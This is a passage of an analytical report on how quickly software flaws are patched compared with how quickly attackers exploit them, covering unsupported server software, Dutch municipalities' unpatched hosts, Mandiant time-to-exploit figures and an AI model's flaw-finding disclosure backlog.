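The largest remaining unknown is whether the Red Hat servers are patched. In reply to Noodén, Rapier (2026) reported that 6.8 million servers in Shodan's data were running OpenSSH 7.4, a version from December 2016, and only about 105,000 were running 10.2. Marek (2026) guessed that the 7.4 servers were mostly Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and its relatives. Bern (2026) then checked one such machine and found it was still getting security fixes through a paid support service. A scan can't show how many of the others have such a contract. The number of servers is also uncertain, as Bitsight's *OpenBSD Project OpenSSH Global Footprint* lists only 2.9 million with version 7.4.

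### Software that no longer gets fixes

When support ends and the owner has no such contract, there is usually no patch to install. In *The Last of the Apaches*, Arakas, Pallis and colleagues (2026) used Censys data to measure how common end-of-life versions of six products are: the web servers Apache and Nginx, the scripting language PHP, the databases MySQL and MariaDB, and Squid, which stores copies of web pages to speed up access. Of the 44.3 million hosts running at least one of these products, more than 6 million had at least one version that its maker no longer supported. The share was highest for PHP, at 61%.

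| Hosts with an unsupported version | October 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Share of the product's hosts, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 4.27 million | 3.54 million | 3.56 million | 17.3% |
| Apache | 666,000 | 446,000 | 543,000 | 5.4% |
| MariaDB | 237,000 | 221,000 | 202,000 | 17.1% |
| MySQL | 47,000 | 35,000 | 31,000 | 1.3% |

The total of 6 million omits some unsupported hosts and includes some whose distributor still fixes the software. Arakas and colleagues counted every host with an unknown version as supported. They also found that their list of versions had missed about 3 million hosts running unsupported Nginx, but left them out to keep the snapshots comparable. A distributor may also keep fixing a version after its developers stop. Public support for the OpenSSL version in Ubuntu 20.04 ended in September 2023, for example, but Ubuntu continued to backport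 fixes to it. Some of the 6 million are therefore out of date only by version number, as most of West and Moore's Ubuntu servers were.

Cloud hosting gave no consistent advantage. In September 2025, only 0.8% of the Apache hosts in Google's cloud were running an unsupported version, compared with an average of 4.1% across networks, but for Nginx the share was 31% in Google's cloud and 17% on average. This fits West and Moore's finding that cloud servers got backports quickly but were no better at moving to new versions. The share also varied widely between countries, from 6.5% of hosts in France to 28.6% in China. Wealth explains only some of this variation, since Germany's share was 25.2%.

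Many hosts also ran operating systems that were past the end of support. About half of the expired Ubuntu hosts had been out of standard support for nearly two years. Ubuntu offers five more years of fixes, but the owner has to switch them on, and a scan can't detect whether they have. Around 10% of the expired hosts were too old even for these extended fixes. Another 264,000 hosts ran versions of Windows Server that had expired 17 years earlier.

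A survival curve, which follows a fixed group of machines as owners patch them, does not fit unsupported hosts. When a new flaw is found in unsupported software, the owner has to upgrade to a newer version, which may break other programs, or take the machine offline. The number of unsupported hosts can also rise, because every host still running a version joins the group when its support ends. Arakas and colleagues give this as part of the reason some counts rose again between September 2025 and January 2026.

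The Nginx figures give a rough idea of the pace. The number of unsupported hosts fell by about a sixth in 15 months, and at that rate it would take nearly five years to halve. Individual owners may be moving faster than this, since newly expired versions hide some of the upgrades. Still, the effect on a mixed population is easy to calculate. Let u be the unsupported share, h the half-life of patching on supported hosts and H the half-life of replacement on unsupported ones. Then

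S(t) = (1 − u) · 2^(−t/h) + u · 2^(−t/H).

Suppose 100,000 hosts have a flaw that affects every version. The unsupported share, u, is 13.5% (6 million out of 44.3 million), and the number of vulnerable hosts halves every 30 days among supported hosts (h) and every 1,750 days among unsupported ones (H). After 180 days, about 14,000 hosts are still vulnerable, and roughly nine in ten of them are unsupported. Cutting h to 15 days would get nearly all the remaining supported hosts patched by then, but about 12,600 unsupported ones would still be vulnerable.

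Unsupported hosts also accumulate flaws, so an attacker has more of them to exploit each year and little need to act quickly. In January 2026, 523,301 of the 543,086 hosts with unsupported Apache were running a version with at least one flaw rated critical. Arakas and colleagues matched version numbers and did not test the hosts, so some hosts may have backported fixes and others may be honeypots.

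## Dutch municipalities: why known flaws stay open

*The Unpatchables* (Ethembabaoglu, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2024) examines why Dutch municipalities leave known flaws open. It combines scan data on 322 of the 346 municipalities with interviews of the people who ran the systems, since a scan can show that an exposed system still has an old flaw but not why. Municipalities hold personal data on their residents and need separate software for many of their services, and the staff interviewed felt they had too few people to keep it all secure.

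The municipalities had registered their internet addresses with the IBD, the response team that warns Dutch local governments about security problems. In November 2022 the researchers looked up these addresses in Censys and Shodan. They found 3,402 hosts that answered, but only 578 revealed the version of at least one program. The researchers matched those versions to published flaws and identified 154 vulnerable hosts in 94 municipalities, most often running old versions of OpenSSH or Apache.

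The researchers then interviewed 29 administrators and security staff at 16 IT departments, which together served 54 municipalities. Each department received a list of its hosts beforehand so that staff could check them. Discussing specific servers made it harder for people to give flattering answers. For example, several interviewees felt they should fix every vulnerability, but the scans showed that some of them had not.

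### What the staff confirmed

Staff checked 42 of the software versions found by the scans, and all 42 were correct. This is good evidence for the method, but because the sample is small, the true error rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). Only 15 of the 42 versions came from vulnerable hosts. The other 27 came from Microsoft services, whose version numbers were too general to match to particular flaws.

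The checks also covered only version numbers, and nobody tested whether the flaws were exploitable. None of the 29 interviewees knowingly used backports, but an administrator can receive them from a Linux distributor without noticing. One interviewee had not patched some servers because their software came directly from Debian, which the interviewee trusted to supply "a decent package". Debian does backport security fixes, so those servers may have been safe, like most of the Ubuntu servers West and Moore studied.

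### Whose server is it?

After receiving the lists, some departments replied that they did not recognise the servers or were not responsible for them. The researchers therefore asked each department which addresses it considered its own, and looked those up too. They found 33 vulnerable hosts across the 16 departments.

| Who attributed the host to the municipality | Vulnerable hosts |
|---|---|
| Only the IBD's register | 18 |
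| Only the municipality's IT staff | 6 |
| Both | 9 |

More than half of the vulnerable hosts therefore had no administrator in the IT department who felt responsible for them. The IBD did not have the addresses of another six, so it could not have warned anyone about them. For five of the 16 departments, the two lists had no addresses in common. The hosts on the IBD's list had 107 different critical flaws, compared with 15 for the hosts the staff accepted as theirs. This difference helps explain why central government thought municipalities were in much worse shape than their own staff did.

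Some of the 18 hosts were probably shadow IT, meaning systems that a department buys or sets up without telling the IT staff. One interviewee cited the team that handles complaints about crooked kerb tiles, which has its own application. Outside suppliers often run such systems, and some refused to let the municipality scan their servers. Other address entries may have been out of date. In *Patchwork security*, a dissertation that continues this work, Ethembabaoglu (2026) found that more than 100 municipalities had last updated their addresses with the IBD in 2014. The study cannot distinguish neglected municipal servers from addresses the municipality no longer used.

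Without a register like the IBD's, anyone who wants to warn an owner has to rely on public records of who holds each address. In *‘I’m the mess that you wanted’*, Angelova, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They searched two databases for address ranges labelled "gemeente", the Dutch word for municipality, and removed false matches such as churches, whose names can contain the same word. The search found 58% of the addresses that 292 municipalities had reported to the IBD. Many of the addresses it missed were registered to an internet provider or a shared service centre. Of the addresses it found, 62% were not on the municipalities' lists.

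The results were worse for vulnerable hosts. The public records led to only 14 of the 67 on the municipalities' own lists, along with 207 unlisted ones. Since the lists were incomplete, some of the 207 may have been shadow IT. Small municipalities fared worst, with an average of 91% of the public matches missing from their lists.

This problem affects defenders much more than attackers. An attacker who will take any vulnerable server doesn't need to know who owns it, and one targeting a particular municipality needs to identify only one of its servers correctly. A defender has to find all of the municipality's servers and the person who can repair each one.

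### Four reasons for not patching

The researchers could ask about the 15 vulnerable hosts that staff accepted as theirs, and they sorted the answers into four categories.

| Reason | Hosts | Would a faster warning help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 9 | Yes, if it reached the right person |
| Unable | 3 | No, because staff could not install a patch |
| Retired | 3 | Only if it brought forward the switch-off |
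| Shut down | 0 | Possibly, for a very severe flaw |

Staff were unaware of a problem with nine hosts. In one case, an administrator had retired a server and assumed it was offline. Another host was running on a municipality's network but did not appear in its inventory. All but one of the interviewees used vulnerability scanners, so having a scanner was not enough to make staff aware of every problem.

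In the "unable" cases, staff knew about the flaw but could not fix it themselves. One department ran the servers for several municipalities, which managed their own applications. It had no authority to patch those applications and could not tell which public services a patch might break. At another organisation, the flaw was in a component of a supplier's product, so only the supplier could provide the fix. The security team put the affected server on an isolated network and pressed colleagues to replace the product, but the organisation kept it for business reasons.

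Three hosts were due for retirement. Their software was outdated and another product could do the job better, so nobody gave them much attention in the meantime. One went offline between the scan and the interview.

A vulnerable system can be shut down instead of patched, but nobody had done this to any of the 15. Few interviewees had the power to do so, and municipalities have to keep their services running. For most interviewees, the only example of a shutdown was the response to the flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. Managers accepted the interruption then because the flaw was so severe and it was so unclear which programs contained it.

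A warning could therefore have helped with at most nine of the 15 hosts, or nine of 33 if the 18 disowned hosts are included. Even for those nine, reaching the right person mattered more than sending the warning a few days sooner. In Angelova and colleagues' data, more than half of the hosts on the municipalities' own lists ran software that a newer version had replaced nearly four years earlier, although some may have had backported fixes. Many warnings also never arrived. Ethembabaoglu found that municipal addresses appeared in 67 types of Shadowserver report between 2018 and 2024, but the national response team passed only six types on to the IBD.

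The same organisations could act quickly when a flaw seemed urgent. Dutch government rules require them to deal with the most serious warnings within a week, and interviewees reported acting on these almost at once. The researchers could check this in one case, a flaw in Citrix remote-access products, where all seven affected hosts had the patch within two weeks of the warning.

No type of municipality stood out as safer. Nine of the 12 organisations with a security team had vulnerable hosts, as did two of the four without one, and neither population nor the size of the IT staff made a clear difference. With only 16 organisations, the study could have missed small or moderate effects. Two of the five organisations with no detected vulnerable hosts used products that hide version numbers, so they may have had vulnerable hosts that went undetected.

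### What 89 administrators said

Bondar, Assal and Abdou (2023), in *Why do Internet Devices Remain Vulnerable?*, put similar questions to administrators in 18 countries. They used Censys to find about 4 million devices whose software versions suggested one of nine flaws, including Heartbleed. They looked up the contacts for those addresses in public registers and sent 13,191 of them a survey that named the relevant flaw. They received 89 usable answers.

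Forty of the 89 had fixed the flaw or tried to, and 45 had not. Thirty of those 45 planned to fix it, and 12 had no plans to. Some of the 12 thought the scan was wrong or the repair was not their job. Others were about to retire the server or were running it as a honeypot.

Bondar and colleagues found no link between knowing about a flaw and fixing it, but they counted everyone who planned to fix the flaw as having fixed it. Among those who had already known about the flaw, 61% had fixed it or tried to, compared with 29% of those who had not known. Part of that gap may exist because the second group had only just heard about the flaw and had had less time to act. Still, the survey is weak evidence that warnings make no difference, especially since the Heartbleed experiment found that they did.

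The administrators also rated nine possible obstacles. They gave the highest ratings to the risk that an update would break other software and to dependence on outside companies, and the lowest to not knowing how to carry out the repair. Only the difference between the compatibility risk and this lack of knowledge was statistically clear, so the order of the other obstacles means little.

Administrators also cited internal politics, a lack of time and staff, and servers that belonged to customers. One hosting company gave customers 24 hours to fix a flaw before blocking their traffic, while others only passed on the warning. Another respondent had inherited a server from a colleague who had recently died, and had not fully realised that it was open to the internet. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on interviews with 24 people about how hosting providers handle reports of flaws, found that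 providers usually considered clear, technical emails but did not always act on them. The web agencies that might have to make the repair were harder to reach.

The survey's main weakness is that the respondents selected themselves. Fewer than 1% of the contacts answered, and those who did read emails about security problems and were willing to discuss them with strangers. Owners who had forgotten a server or ignored their mail are missing, so the survey probably overstates the share of vulnerable systems that get fixed. Half of the answers concerned a single Apache flaw. The Dutch interviewees were volunteers too, but the researchers could check what they said against independent evidence about their servers.

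### Which delays AI tools could shorten

None of these studies tested AI tools, but the reasons they found suggest where such tools might help. They would probably help most with finding forgotten systems and their owners. An AI agent could compare scan results with contracts, invoices and old support tickets to suggest who should deal with each server. Simpler tools already do some of this. Ethembabaoglu describes British government trials in which automated discovery was often good enough, and turned up old domains that staff thought they had shut down. But a tool can't make a department accept responsibility for a server or give the IT staff authority over it.

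AI could also speed up testing. An agent could install a patch on a copy of the system, check whether the applications still worked, and repair some of what broke. This would address the administrators' main worry, compatibility. It might also ease the shortage of staff and skills, which *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) lists among the reasons organisations don't patch. But testing this way requires a realistic copy and someone who knows what the applications are supposed to do. The department that feared breaking other municipalities' services lacked that knowledge.

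Replacing a system is harder to speed up. AI could help rewrite an old application or move its data, but the municipality would still have to choose a product, sign a contract, retrain staff and agree on downtime. Suppliers also cause delays. An interviewee in Ethembabaoglu's dissertation said organisations sometimes wait up to a month for a supplier to deal with a patch request.

Suppose a repair takes 60 days: 2 for the warning to arrive, 20 to find the person responsible, 8 for testing and 30 waiting for the supplier. These figures are invented, except the 30 days for the supplier. An instant warning would cut the total to 58 days. AI tools that made the search and the testing ten times faster would instead cut it to about 35 days, 30 of them spent waiting for the supplier.

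## Known exploited flaws: attack dates against patch dates

Researchers need both attack dates and patch dates to judge whether patching is fast enough, but they have attack dates for only a small minority of flaws.

### Exploits and patches from 2008 to 2012

An early comparison by Nappa and colleagues used data on ten Windows desktop programs, collected by Symantec security software on 8.4 million machines. The median half-life across all the flaws was 45 days. Even for professionals it was 18 days on security analysts' machines and 24 on software developers' machines.

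The researchers then checked how many machines had the patch when an exploit first appeared. They could date an exploit for 54 of the 1,593 flaws, Dumitraș explains in *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching*. Thirteen of the 54 appeared in records of real attacks and 50 in Exploit DB, a public collection of exploit code, with nine in both. On the date of the earliest record, between 11% and 100% of the vulnerable machines were still unpatched, with a median of 86%. For the typical flaw, then, at most 14% of machines had the patch when the exploit appeared, and probably fewer, because people take time to notice and record an exploit while owners keep patching.

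Most of these dates mark the publication of exploit code, which attackers may never have used. But the exploits that were used in attacks also appeared early, and for all but one of them, more than half of the machines were still unpatched at that point. The study covers desktop programs, which attackers usually reach by sending someone a file or luring them to a web page, so its figures may not hold for exposed systems.

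One of the flaws affected two Adobe programs, Flash Player and Reader. Patching began three days after disclosure for Flash and nine days for Reader, and the Reader patch took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines. A machine with an up-to-date Flash Player could still be attacked through Reader, and attackers used both routes in 2011.

These figures limit how much attackers could have gained by moving faster. If 86% of machines are still vulnerable when the exploit appears, an exploit ready on the day of the patch would have reached 100%, or about a sixth more. The gain is much larger for a flaw that owners patch quickly. In the most extreme case, where only 11% of machines were still vulnerable, an immediate exploit would have reached nine times as many.

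### How a flaw gets onto CISA's list

Studies of more recent flaws usually start from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA created it for US federal agencies, which must repair the listed flaws by a deadline, but many companies also use it to decide what to patch first. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker, and there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it or tried to. Published exploit code alone does not count as evidence. The list had about 1,380 entries in July 2025.

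Much of CISA's evidence comes from reports by companies and researchers, which can take a while to arrive. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, measured the delay with a network of servers in Amazon's cloud that accepted connections but never replied. About 300 servers ran at a time, each for around ten minutes before another at a new address replaced it, so the network covered about 30,000 addresses a day. The researchers compared the incoming traffic with rules that security products use to recognise known attacks, and between March 2021 and March 2023 they found attacks on 63 newly published flaws.

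In half of the cases compared with CISA's list, the listening servers recorded attacks more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw. The real gap may be longer, because the servers would not have recorded attacks aimed only at a few chosen companies.

The study also suggests that a flaw's first attack can be a poor guide to when most attacks happen. The disclosure process protected users only 56% of the time when measured by the order of events in each flaw's history. When Pauley and colleagues counted attack traffic instead, they found that filtering rules would have stopped 95% of it. That figure assumes every operator installed each rule automatically, so the share actually stopped was probably lower. Still, most attacks came after a defence existed, even where the first attack had come before it.

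### Current repair times

In the most recent large measurement, by Moody's, organisations took a median of 87 days from disclosure to repair a known exploited flaw, compared with 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data came from Bitsight in February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

A gap of 20 days is small, given that attackers were known to be using one group of flaws and not the other. But owners may not have known about the attacks for the whole 87 days, since a flaw can be public for weeks before CISA lists it. Slow patching may also make a flaw more attractive to attackers, which would raise the median for exploited flaws. The comparison therefore can't show how much sooner owners patch because of a listing. Moody's also warned that repair times may have changed since February.

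Kopriva used 30 months of daily Shodan counts to track listed flaws from outside. Shodan could recognise only 200 to 250 of the 1,380 flaws, or about one in six. For most of them, the number of vulnerable addresses fell slowly, in a nearly straight line, and gradually levelled off. Some of the slowness may be due to backported fixes that Shodan failed to recognise.

These lines probably show a later part of the same process as the survival curves that drop steeply in the first weeks, though they look different. Kopriva's data began in early 2023, when some of the flaws were two to four years old and the owners who patch quickly had long since done so. If the remaining systems have a half-life of five years, 71% of them are still vulnerable after 30 months, and over that period the curve stays within about 1.3 percentage points of a straight line.

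The few sharp drops that were not errors in Shodan's data came from owners removing old systems. For example, the number of servers with three flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software fell steeply in late April and early May 2023, after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013 on 11 April. Kopriva found some exceptions to slow patching, including a 2019 flaw in Citrix products that had almost disappeared.

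| Population | What the figure measures | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Popular websites with Heartbleed, 2014 | Half-life of one flaw | About 2 at most |
| Windows desktop programs, 2008–2012 | Median of the half-lives of many flaws | 45 |
| Organisations in Bitsight's data, exploited flaws, 2026 | Median time from disclosure to repair | 87 |
| Organisations in Bitsight's data, other flaws, 2026 | Median time from disclosure to repair | 107 |

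These figures cover different software and different owners, and they don't all count the same thing, so they don't show that patching has slowed since 2014. Suppose a company has ten vulnerable servers and patches nine on day 5 and the last on day 87. It took 5 days to patch half of its servers, but 87 days to patch them all. A study that counts organisations will therefore report much slower repairs than one that counts machines.

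### Mandiant's time-to-exploit figures

The most quoted figures for attackers' speed come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. For flaws it knows attackers have used, it averages the time from the patch to the first known attack, counting that time as negative if the attack came first.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
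| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The two oldest figures appear in SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concludes from the 2025 estimate that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is available.

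That conclusion holds only for flaws that attackers use, and those are rare. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026. CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVE entries for the year by September, so about two in every thousand were known to have been exploited. Expecting attackers to have a week's head start on every new flaw would therefore be wrong in nearly every case, but it is hard to know in advance which flaws will be the exceptions.

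The measurement's starting point may also have changed. The count starts at public disclosure in SoS-VO's summary of the earlier work, but at the patch in Help Net Security's account of the 2023 figure. This could just be loose wording, but disclosure and patch can be more than a year apart, as they were for one of Ubuntu's OpenSSH backports.

The attack dates are uncertain too. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims often don't publish the date of the first attack, or give only a month or quarter, so some dates in the 2023 sample are estimates. If investigators get better at finding old break-ins, the average will fall even if attackers don't change their behavior.

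More recent figures also allow less time for a flaw's first attack to be counted. Mandiant published the 2023 analysis in October 2024, so a flaw disclosed in December 2023 could have been first attacked nine months or more later and still been included. The 2025 estimate came out in March 2026, about three months at most after a flaw disclosed in December 2025. The average omits any first attack after that, which makes exploitation in 2025 look faster than it will once all the attacks are known.

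### Why the average fell below zero

The share of zero-days has a large effect on the average. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample before a patch existed and the other 41 only afterwards. SC Magazine UK's *Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Mostly Zero-Days* gives the zero-day share as six in ten for 2020 to 2022 and seven in ten for 2023. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a report by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, which found that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022.

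To see how much this matters, suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 60 days after it, and only the share of zero-days changes.

| Share of zero-days | Mean time-to-exploit | Median time-to-exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 days | −20 days |
| 70% | 4 days | −20 days |
| 80% | −4 days | −20 days |

The mean drops by 16 days and turns negative, although no attacker in the example got faster. The median stays the same because the middle-ranked flaw is a zero-day in all three rows.

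The same reasoning applies to Mandiant's data. If six in ten of the flaws from 2020 to 2022 were zero-days, the median time-to-exploit was already negative then. The published means were still positive, at 44 and 32 days, because attackers started using some flaws long after the patch. The mean's drop below zero in 2024 therefore can't mark the point when attackers began exploiting most flaws before the patch. The mean falls when late exploitation becomes rarer or when zero-days become more common.

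Rapid7 (2023) studied 50 notable flaws and attacks from 2022 and found a median of one day from disclosure to exploitation. Attackers exploited 56% of the flaws within seven days. Mandiant's mean for 2021 and 2022 was 32 days. The two figures don't contradict each other, because one is a median and the other a mean, and their samples and starting points differ. But they give very different impressions of how much time defenders had.

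A few extreme cases can also shift a mean substantially. Google counted 127 exploited flaws for 2025, so a fall in the mean from −1 to −7 days is a total change of 762 days. If investigators discovered that spies had used just two of those flaws for a year before the patch, that could account for nearly all of the change, unless the analysts remove such outliers. Intrusions can last that long. Kutscher describes one family of malware that stayed in victims' networks for nearly 400 days.

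Zero-days became more common, and Help Net Security also reports that attackers got faster at exploiting flaws after a patch. The two effects are hard to separate in the 2023 figures. If every zero-day counts as an attack on day 0, the other 41 flaws must have averaged 17 days for the overall mean to be 5 days. If attackers used the zero-days ten days early on average, the other 41 must have averaged about 40 days. A defender deciding how quickly to install patches needs the average for those 41 flaws, which can't be worked out from the overall mean alone.

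The timing of the decline also does not fit AI agents as the cause. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–2019 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, before AI agents could carry out much of an intrusion. Even for 2025, Kutscher does not consider AI the direct cause of breaches and attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures.

### The change in 2026

There is better evidence of a change since then, but it concerns the number of exploited flaws more than the average delay. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the monthly figures. The last row of this table comes from subtracting those figures.

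| Average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws first exploited after the patch | about 2.5 | about 7 |

The number of flaws that attackers began using only after a patch was released more than doubled. Zero-days increased much less, and a good part of their increase came from August, which had 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be about nine a month, close to the 2025 level.

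Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program, which can reveal the flaw, and to adapt published exploit code. The counts can't confirm this. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, since monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The number of exploited flaws would have risen even if attackers had kept exploiting the same small share of new ones.

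AI may also be changing which flaws become public. Of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries, 50% let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at important software. One such agent, built by Hacktron AI, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products without human help. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The attackers may not have used AI.

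The average time-to-exploit could rise in 2026 because zero-days make up a smaller share of exploited flaws, down from about 76% in 2025 to about 62% in the first eight months of 2026. With the delays from the earlier example, −20 days for zero-days and 60 for other flaws, the mean would go from about −1 to about 10 days. Attackers would appear to have slowed down, even though they were exploiting more than twice as many patched flaws each month as in 2025.

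Some defenders now plan for attacks to begin as soon as a patch is released. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the patch. Announcing a new policy in November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra 30 days no longer make sense because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich calls zero days from patch to exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave. This is a sensible planning assumption and fits with tests of how well AI models write exploits, but it is not a measured average.

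Many of the companies behind these figures sell protection against the problem they describe. Rapid7 sells software for finding and repairing flaws, Bitsight sells ratings of how well organisations do this, and Mandiant sells investigations and security advice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) warns about autonomous attackers and also promotes Google's own AI Threat Defense product. These companies' data is worth using because few outsiders can collect it, but they choose which average to publish, and short attack times and long repair times both help their sales. Nappa and colleagues also relied on a security company's data, and one of them worked there, but they published their method in enough detail for others to criticise it.

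### What extra speed is worth to an attacker

How much attackers gain by arriving earlier depends on how fast owners patch. The table below shows the share of systems still vulnerable when an attacker arrives, assuming a constant half-life. The four arrival times come from the discussion above. One half-life is that of popular websites with Heartbleed, and the other is the Moody's median, a rough stand-in for slow patching.

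| Attacker arrives after the patch by | Still vulnerable, 2-day half-life | Still vulnerable, 87-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | under 0.1% | 61% |
| 32 days | under 0.1% | 77% |
| 5 days | 18% | 96% |
| 0 days | 100% | 100% |

With slow patching, an attacker who arrives after 5 days instead of 63 finds over 50% more vulnerable systems, and arriving immediately adds only about 4% more. With very fast patching, an attacker who arrives immediately finds more than five times as many targets as one who arrives after 5 days. Some systems in real populations, including those popular websites, stay unpatched, so the middle column's figures for later days are too low.

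For most flaws, then, attacks began while the great majority of systems were still vulnerable, so AI wouldn't help attackers much by saving them a few more days. It could make a bigger difference by letting them use more of the flaws they now ignore, or attack more of the systems that stay vulnerable. The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers had the most success with a flaw in the first two years after disclosure, which is much longer than any of the delays in Mandiant's series.

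A patch can still prevent many break-ins after a zero-day attack. One of the most exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was in Microsoft's SharePoint server software. At least two groups of attackers used it before the patch, and three more began afterwards. Mandiant's average counts only the first of these attacks, so the flaw is included as one exploited before the patch. But an owner who patched on the first day could still have kept out the three later groups.

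## Claude Mythos Preview: when AI finds flaws faster than they are fixed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

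Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it could write exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried most about its ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never exploited one on its own. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for a working attack in the evening and have one the next morning.

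Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to get there first. Its Project Glasswing programme gave early access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Willison (2026) thought restricting access sounded necessary. In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access to its newer models, which security professionals can apply for.

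### From candidates to fixes

Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. For some of these unconfirmed findings, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

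| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of candidates in May comes from Anthropic's first progress report. The other May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, as real flaws. They reviewed the candidates that seemed most serious first, so the rate for the other 31,590 could be different.

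Maintainers received about 3,500 new reports between the two dates and released 532 fixes. The number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled. At that rate of fixing, clearing them would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. But the rate has probably increased. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 202 fixes about five months after the launch. Unless it counted differently, about two thirds of the 629 fixes came after that.

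In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) called it strange in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Anthropic had explained the low number by saying that many flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get, that some fixes came out without an announcement, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because by late August maintainers had had at least 90 days to deal with all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group, 61% of the group would still have had no known fix in November. Some of the unfixed flaws were probably false alarms, or bugs the maintainers had decided not to fix.

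Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws already fixed, since 455 of the 530 serious ones reported by then were still open. If so, it understates how long patching takes, as does a half-life that leaves out the hosts nobody ever patches.

Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, at a time when open-source maintainers had fixed only 97. The customers could change their own code without waiting for an outside volunteer to read a report.

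The flaws in these totals also vary widely in their value to an attacker. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the Firefox flaws only help an attacker who has already taken over part of the browser through another flaw.

### A fix that nobody has installed

Maintainers have released the 629 fixes as new versions, but Anthropic warns that owners may not have installed them widely. For a server program, owners may also have to wait for a Linux distributor to backport the fix, as they did for OpenSSH fixes on Ubuntu.

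One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and let an attacker forge a website's certificate. The maintainers have fixed it, but a camera or router with its own copy of the library stays vulnerable until the manufacturer releases an update and the owner installs it. Many embedded devices still lacked such an update weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed.

Finding more flaws therefore doesn't make exposed systems safer until the last of these steps is done. Before then, it can make them less safe, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. If maintainers cleared the whole backlog in a month, attackers could study thousands of fixes while owners were still installing them.

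### Turning fixes into exploits

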